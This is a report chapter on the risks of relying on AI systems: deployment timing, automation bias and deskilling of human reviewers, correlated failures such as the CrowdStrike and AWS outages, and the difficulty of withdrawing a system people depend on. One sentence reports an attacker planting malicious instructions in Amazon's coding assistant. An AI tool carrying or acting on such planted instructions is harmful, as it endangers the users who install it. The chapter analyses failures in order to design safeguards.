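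Firms, like regulators, can have reasons to go slowly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a single firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. In this real-options model, the freedom to invest later has value, which the firm gives up when it commits. Full deployment has a large cost that the firm can't recover, and the installed system gets only part of the benefit of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs little and earns nothing, but it teaches the firm skills that will make a later deployment more profitable.

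In this model, the prospect of better AI can make a firm less willing to deploy today's AI. Suppose the firm expects AI to be 80% better in the next period. If the installed system would capture only a fifth of that improvement, full deployment is worth −0.098 in Tewari's arbitrary units, compared with 0.014 for waiting and 0.117 for a pilot. If the system is modular enough that the firm can easily replace the AI model inside it and capture four-fifths of the improvement, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

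Greater uncertainty about future AI also favours waiting and pilots, because the firm can take advantage of good surprises and ignore bad ones. But a pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to later profit than it costs. A firm that learns how to check an AI system's work can use that skill with next year's model, though it may have to relearn the model's quirks. This kind of caution may partly explain the shallow use of AI found in surveys of American businesses, though the surveys don't measure it.

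Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI companies, describes the numbers as illustrations. The model also leaves out the details of competition, though a firm that waits can lose customers to rivals. The advice on modular design is also useful for limiting dependence. But Tewari counts only the deploying firm's profits, so a firm could follow Tewari's advice perfectly and still deploy a dangerous system years before society would want it to.

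## Keeping people able to notice failures and take over

The 12 dispatchers who remain at the emergency dispatch service, like the hospital pharmacists, count as a fallback because they used to do the work all day. Whether they could still do it next year depends on how they spend their time until then. Their managers probably also expect them to notice the system's mistakes, which is a separate ability and may fade sooner.

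### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why noticing failures and taking over both get harder as the machines get better. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers human operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

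Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may now be a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom lessons can't replace that. They also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher who takes over during an outage doesn't have that time to find out which ambulances are free and which callers are still waiting.

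Watching for failures is no easier. According to the experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Suppose a dispatcher reviews 80 of the system's calls per shift, 220 shifts a year. If the system just meets its limit of 1 grave error in 100,000 calls, the dispatcher will come across one about every six years. An alarm can detect some failures, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making people write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

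A company installs a machine because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to confirm its decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and a good system's mistakes often do. Ibrahim and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with language models, because more capable models make more convincing errors.

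Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills, and running the process manually presumably also kept the operators in practice.

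### How often people accept wrong answers

Many organisations try to make AI safer by having a person approve each decision. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

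This is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but the effect may be a different size in a clinic. The experimenters made the advice wrong far more often than a real product would, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

A smaller study in Sánchez's review does include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. With the prompts, the figure was 39%, perhaps because the readers took the lack of a prompt as an all-clear. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

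A difference of that size could decide whether human approval makes the dispatch service safe enough. Suppose its system makes 1 grave error in 50,000 calls, twice the limit, and a dispatcher must approve each decision. If dispatchers catch 71% of the errors, about 1 call in 172,000 still goes gravely wrong, which is within the limit. If they catch 39%, the rate is about 1 in 82,000, which exceeds it. Mammogram readers' catch rates are a poor guide to dispatchers', so the service has to measure its own before it can count approval as a safeguard.

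Training people to evaluate a system's output does not always stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

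Random assignment makes it likely that the bad advice caused the gap. But every doctor had access to AI, so part of the gap may come from one group missing out on good advice, and the trial can't separate that effect from automation bias. There was also no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez points out, so the course may have reduced the problem even though it didn't prevent it.

People can also reject good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result shows that a human approver can lose much of the benefit of a good system, as well as let through a bad system's errors.

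Combining people and AI works well in some jobs. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when people can check its output with little effort, as when it marks a spot on a scan for a radiologist to look at. Checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

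Checking also gets harder as call volume grows. If the 12 dispatchers did nothing else in their eight-hour shifts, they would have just under six minutes to review each of the system's 1,000 daily calls. At 2,000 calls, they would have less than three. The system can handle the extra calls, so managers may not notice that the time for each review has halved.

Even a careful reviewer may not see a pattern spread across thousands of cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time. Somebody has to add up the results across patients, which is hard for someone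 who approves decisions one at a time.

### Whether people lose the skill itself

The studies so far measure misplaced trust while the AI is present. A fallback depends on how people perform without it.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma,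 a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

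| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither study settles the matter. The Polish one compares two periods without random assignment. Between the two, Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, which suggests the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

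The Norwegian researchers planned their trial in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier results. But their result for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

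Both results could be right. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. Pedersen and colleagues think that such an effect might disappear if a hospital withdrew the AI permanently. A sudden outage is more like the Polish case, because it affects people who are used to having help.

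The Polish figures also show how a comparison made only after a system is introduced can mislead. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and afterwards in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures can make the AI look beneficial, although both are below the original rate. An organisation should therefore measure its staff's performance before introducing a system, because it can't recover that baseline later.

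Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library (a set of ready-made code). A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

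The experiment is good evidence that AI reduced what people learned in that session, but the quiz came straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what they would have known a year later. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, also published the results for different ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
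| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own methods, the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. Still, those who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who left everything to the AI.

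Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among newer programmers who reached a major university contest, those whose records shifted more towards these signs tended to do better without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which filtered out people who had used AI to avoid practising and left those who had used it to practise better. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, so an employer needs a test without AI to tell them apart.

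### Practice and drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them a simulator if managers would not accept that. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions.

Aviation rules require pilots to practise some skills. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft in the past 90 days, though they can use an approved simulator. The rule doesn't specify how much of each flight they must fly by hand. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew then stalled the plane, which could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. American regulators have since encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

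The dispatch service could have each of its 12 dispatchers work one day a month without the system. Together they would answer about 300 calls a month this way, or 1% of the total. This would lead to more errors if the system is better than they are. For example, if the dispatchers make a grave error in 1 of every 10,000 calls and the system in 1 of every 100,000, the practice days would cause about one extra grave error every three years. The service could reduce this risk by having the system monitor these calls and alert a supervisor when its assessment differs sharply from the dispatcher's.

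Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than most organisations would arrange, and their results still fell. If the cause was a loss of focus, more hours without AI would not necessarily help. The service should score the practice days, compare the scores with those from before the system arrived, and tell the dispatchers how they did.

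Unannounced drills test whether people can take over without time to prepare, as they would have to in a real outage. The service could switch the system off for a few dispatchers at an hour they don't know in advance, with a supervisor ready to switch it back on. Some drills should begin with wrong answers from the system instead of a blank screen, to test whether dispatchers notice a subtle failure. These drills should use acted calls so that no real caller is at risk.

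Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. Written procedures can't cover every case, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own judgment. None of the trials described here tested drills, so the case for drills rests mostly on her reasoning and on experience in industries such as aviation.

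### Planted errors and limits on reviewing

A service can measure over-reliance directly by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. In airport security, for example, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

The dispatch service could plant 60 wrong decisions a month among its 30,000 calls, or five for each dispatcher. If the dispatchers caught all 60, the service could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like those. It would learn much less about any one dispatcher, since someone who misses a third of errors still has about a 13% chance of catching all five. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, or the service will learn only that its staff can spot obvious mistakes.

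Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. Each dispatcher would encounter about one a week, compared with one real error every six years. Bainbridge objected to making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The service can partly avoid this by telling dispatchers that supervisors plant some errors, revealing each one afterwards, and making sure none can send an ambulance to the wrong place.

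The service also has to count how often reviewers reject correct decisions, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error without being any use as a reviewer. For numerical judgements, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure called weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a dispatcher first thinks an ambulance should arrive within 20 minutes, the system recommends 10, and the dispatcher settles on 12, the weight is 0.8, because the dispatcher moved eight of the ten minutes. To use this measure, the service must ask for the dispatcher's own answer before showing the system's. That takes time, but it also makes the dispatcher think about the call.

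Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors overrule an AI and regularly assessing how well they do without it, but says that both ideas need testing. An overruling rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that doctors have stopped checking its work. Planting errors to see whether doctors catch them helps distinguish the two.

Warnings on the screen can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. Half of ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group of doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement seems worth having, but the light works only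 if the other models don't make the same mistake, and doctors might eventually trust it as uncritically as they trusted the advice.

The simplest remedy is to limit each reviewer's workload. If a proper review takes five minutes, the dispatch service needs about 83 hours of reviewing a day, or more than ten full shifts. It could instead review a random sample of calls, plus every call where the system's confidence was low, but then it could no longer claim that a person approves every decision. Reviewers should also switch to other work every half-hour or so, if Bainbridge's figure holds for this kind of task. Limiting the workload gives reviewers time to check, but the service still needs to plant errors to find out whether they use it.

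Some failures happen too fast for people to notice them and take over. Bainbridge thought that a process that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Practising every skill that a machine has taken over would waste time on obsolete skills and leave less for useful ones. If an AI becomes far more reliable than any person, keeping people in practice may also mean giving some patients or callers worse service.

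A skill is worth keeping if people would need it sooner than they could relearn it. The dispatch service can apply this test with the times in its register. It has to keep its staff able to judge how urgent a call is, but it can let them forget how to write up call records.

The skills people need to recognise the system's mistakes are also worth keeping, unless something else would catch those mistakes. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily look up the exact form of a command. They tested whether people could read code, understand the ideas behind it and find errors. A programmer who can still do those things can supervise an AI even after forgetting the commands.

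An organization needs only enough people with a given skill to run the fallback when the autonomous system fails. A hospital may need a few pharmacists on every shift who can set doses by hand, while the others can let that skill lapse. Managers should name those people and check that enough of them remain when staff leave.

This becomes harder when the people who learned the work before it was automated retire. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The dispatch service will have the same problem when it hires someone who has never answered an emergency call alone. Monthly practice maintains a skill but may not be enough to build one, so new dispatchers will probably need to answer calls without the system for their first months, while experienced colleagues are still there to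 teach them.

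## Preventing one fault from stopping many services

The emergency dispatch service can't count on a neighbouring service to take its overflow calls if both lose the same AI system at the same time. Correlated failures like this can make fallbacks fail even when they would easily cope with a single failure.

### The average day and the worst day

Suppose 1,000 dispatch services each have a system that fails one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of one service is down each day, and seven or more are down on the same day only about once in 33 years. Now suppose all 1,000 services run copies of one system, and the copies always fail on the same day. The average is still one failed service a day, but about every 2.7 years the whole country loses its dispatch systems at once.

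The worst day matters because help is limited. A national reserve team that could stand in for ten services would be enough on almost every day if failures were independent, but it would cover only 1% of the need if the copies failed together.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. If only 10% of each system's failures came from a cause shared by all of them, the country would still lose all the systems at once about every 27 years.

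A good safety record can hide this risk. After the 1,000 copies have run for 300 days without a failure, a fault that stops every copy together has had only 300 days to appear. By the 3/N rule, the record supports a limit of only 1 day in 100 for that kind of fault. The copies' combined 300,000 days of service support a limit of 1 in 100,000 only for faults that occur independently in each copy.

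### A bad update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches companies' computers for signs of attack, and it regularly sends customers small files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed computers around the world on 19 July 2024. The file format allowed for 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the program supplied only 20. In the company's tests, and in several files that customers had already received, the entry for the 21st piece accepted any value, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

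Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was available for 78 minutes. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft put this at under 1% of all Windows computers. But the affected machines included ones that hospitals and airlines needed. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that were already crashing at every restart. It took ten days to get about 99% of the affected software back online.

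AI tools can spread faults in the same way. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026).

### A shared supplier

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, customers in its Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services also use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the program that updates the database's internet addresses. AWS ran three copies of this program so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another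 copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. None of the copies could repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

They restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. AWS's system for managing its servers relied on the database to keep each one registered. When the database returned, so many servers had to be registered again that registrations expired before the system could finish. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, a backlog of network settings made healthy equipment look faulty, and automatic checks took it out of service.

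The failure also got past arrangements meant to contain it. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but an account system then started returning invalid responses, which locked customers out. AWS had prepared for that system to stop returning responses, but not for it to return invalid ones. Some customers of a data-analysis service lost access in every region because one step in verifying their identity depended on Virginia.

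### An outside event that affects every unit

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and stopped cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not adapted them as the fleet grew.

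A precaution such as remote help can become a bottleneck when many cars need it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every four hours, and 20 remote staff can each answer 30 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, the staff receive 250 requests an hour and can answer 600. If a blackout makes all 1,000 cars request help at about the same time, the last car waits an hour and forty minutes.

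Waymo told California's regulator that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the worst of the outage, though not all of them were at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also says more than 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo counted stops, and one car can stop several times.

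Besides disrupting traffic, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some of the cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they deal with each car separately, since one car may have to move before another can.

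This is consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, because crashes per mile don't measure what happens when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed how Waymo managed its operations and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

Waymo's cars have had shared problems since then. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery during the holiday gridlock of 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. When heavy rain flooded streets that November, Waymo had tracked the storm, and it reduced its fleet before pausing the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* describes only two cars in trouble. A flood tests the cars differently from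 a blackout, but reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck in either.

A large failure in China is harder to classify. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, and that the police blamed a "system failure". Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stuck for hours, though nobody was reported hurt. Baidu had still not commented on the cause four weeks later.

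After Baidu's outage, China stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits, so neither Baidu nor its competitors could add robotaxis or expand to new cities, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not immediately confirm. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that regulators had paused permits over a Baidu incident at least once before.

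### A shared signal

Systems from unrelated makers can still fail together if they all rely on the same signal. Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the time as well as positioning data, and phone networks and power grids use that time to synchronize their equipment. On 26 January 2016, while the US Air Force was retiring an old satellite, a software fault made other satellites broadcast a time correction that was wrong by about 13 microseconds (millionths of a second). GPS positions stayed accurate, but telecommunications equipment in several countries raised alarms for around 12 hours.

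A good clock on the ground can keep accurate time for that long without a satellite. It does not help if it keeps adjusting itself to an incorrect signal, so the equipment also needs a way to detect the error, such as comparing several sources. Ground-based radio can be one of those sources, and its signals are much stronger and harder to jam than satellite signals. The United States switched off its old ground-based network, Loran-C, in 2010 to save money.

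### Many users, one model

Copies of an AI model can also make the same mistakes while everything is running normally. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The US standards agency NIST has warned that this makes correlated failures more likely, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject only 1 good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five reject the same 1 in 10.

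Monoculture can do harm even if the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms hiring from the same group of applicants. Each firm can do better by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but when both switch, the people they hire can be worse overall than when each relied on its own judgement. Two firms judging separately sometimes find a good candidate whom they would both miss if they used the same algorithm. This result is mathematical and doesn't show how often the harm occurs in practice.

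Other researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In 2023 Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text. They found that some people got wrong results from every available system, and that improving one system rarely helped them. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

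Some agreement would occur by chance on multiple-choice questions, and test results don't measure how many real services have failed together. Still, these findings are a reason for caution about using one model to check another. They also suggest that buying from several companies gives less protection than their number implies.

### What the safeguards cost

Staggered updates are probably the cheapest protection. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines first and then to wider groups, pausing between stages to watch for trouble. It also lets customers choose when and where to accept the files. The faulty file crashed computers the next time Windows sent a certain routine message, so even a short first stage would have exposed it. If that stage had covered 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. However, staggering makes most customers wait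 longer for protection against a new attack, which may already be under way.

Some faults take longer to appear, or appear only on larger groups of machines. In December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, went down for more than four hours after the company installed new monitoring software. The software had passed tests on a smaller group of computers, and stored copies of internet addresses hid the damage while the installation continued.

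A second supplier protects against more kinds of failure. If two systems each fail one day in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both are down one day in a million. If 10% of their failures instead have a shared cause, both are down about one day in 10,000, or a hundred times as often. The benefit of a second system therefore depends mostly on how different it is from the first.

Separate teams don't guarantee that difference. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain, partly because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. For the dispatch service, a second supplier should at least get its language model and data centre from different companies than the first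 supplier does.

Using two suppliers is also expensive, because the service has to pay for two systems and keep both working. Splitting 1,000 calls a day equally between them would double the time each needs to collect 300,000 clean calls, from 300 days to 600. The second supplier must also have spare capacity, or it will be overwhelmed when all its competitor's customers switch to it at once. InfoQ (2025) reports that after the AWS outage, engineers debated whether to spread their services over several regions or leave public clouds altogether. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies during the outage, although the copies lagged behind.

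A simpler backup can be more independent than a second advanced system. Dispatchers could use a printed list of questions and a radio. A driverless car could pull over and park without needing anyone's approval. Such backups offer a worse service but are less likely to share the main system's faults. They can still share its power supply, network or staff.

Governments could also cap any one company's share of a critical function. With a cap of 30%, no single supplier's fault could stop more than 30% of dispatch services, but the cap might force the other services to use a worse system. Suppose the best system makes 1 grave error in 200,000 calls and the alternatives make 1 in 100,000. In a country with 20 million emergency calls a year, the cap would raise the number of grave errors from 100 to 170 a year. It would be worthwhile only if the shared outages it prevented did more harm than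 the 70 extra errors. A cap would also achieve little if the competing products ran on the same underlying model.

A less drastic option is to demand more of a company as it grows. LexisNexis (2025) reports that Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want robotaxi companies to need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman wants proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, and Cummings wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't do even the simple queue calculation above.

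### Supervising critical suppliers

No single bank can see how many others would fail with it, so European regulators have begun to supervise some technology suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and in November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, demand information and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

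A supplier does not have to follow the recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier, but that threat is weak if the firms have no alternative.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to finance, and the financial regulators can then set rules for those suppliers and require them to test their resilience and report incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any suppliers. Both regimes are limited to finance, so they only indirectly protect a hospital or dispatch service that uses the same cloud provider.

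### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

The United States has 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and AI isn't one of them. In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it. The new sector would cover organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop or run AI systems, including companies that train models, data centres and makers of specialised chips.

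The group relies on a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A sector must provide common functions, disrupting it must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must stand to gain from coordination. In 2024 the president chose not to add space systems or the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The group argues that AI is different because no existing regulator covers its risks adequately and a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar point about data centres, noting that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

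Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give the sector a lead agency and require its companies to report serious cyber incidents. The government would identify the most important companies, share intelligence about threats and develop security standards. Members of a designated sector can also get free security services, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

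Critics doubt that a new sector is the right tool. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expects departments to fight over who leads it. He also pointed out that a programme launched in July 2026 already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, said the 16 existing sectors vary widely in how well they work. But both expect leading AI developers to come under the system eventually.

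Industry worries about the cost of being designated critical infrastructure. When the government considered designating the space sector, a trade group warned of new requirements without new money, Payload reports. An executive at a data-security company, writing in SC Media, supports designating AI but doesn't want this to slow its deployment.

CSIS's *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security* raised a more basic objection in an earlier debate about cloud computing. It argues that such a fast-changing industry is hard to define and that competition already gives suppliers good reason to recover quickly. It also notes that customers cause many security problems by setting up their services badly, so it recommends helping each existing sector use the cloud safely instead. Much of this applies to AI, though the argument about competition is weaker for correlated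 failures. A supplier loses some business after an outage but doesn't bear all the losses of the hospitals and banks that stopped with it.

The August proposal is mainly about attacks, which are a real danger. Iran struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. But no attacker caused the failures at CrowdStrike and AWS or the wrong GPS signal. A lead agency could use its standards to require staggered updates and tested backups, but the proposal doesn't specify either.

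## Pausing or withdrawing a system that people already need

Staggered updates and backups limit how far a fault spreads, but someone may still have to switch off a faulty system. This gets harder as people depend more on the system, because switching it off then also causes harm.

Suppose the emergency dispatch system handles 1,000 calls a day, and a bad update makes it commit a grave error on 1 call in 100, delaying help to 10 people a day who are in danger of dying. When the service still had 40 dispatchers, it could have switched the system off and had them answer every call. If people make a grave error on 1 call in 10,000, the dispatchers would have made one every ten days. The 12 who remain can answer only 300 calls a day. If 1 caller in 20 is in danger of dying, switching the system off would leave 700 calls a day unanswered, about 35 of them from people in danger of dying, so the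 service would do less harm by leaving the faulty system on.

With 40 dispatchers, the service should switch the system off once it makes more than 1 grave error in 10,000 calls. After cutting to 12, stopping completely makes sense only if the system fails more than 35 of the 50 callers in danger each day, an error rate 350 times as high. The service probably didn't notice that it was raising its shut-off point that far when it let the dispatchers go. Its threats to stop also become less believable, because a supplier that knows the service can't manage without its product has less reason to fear losing the contract.

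### Removing Claude from US defence systems

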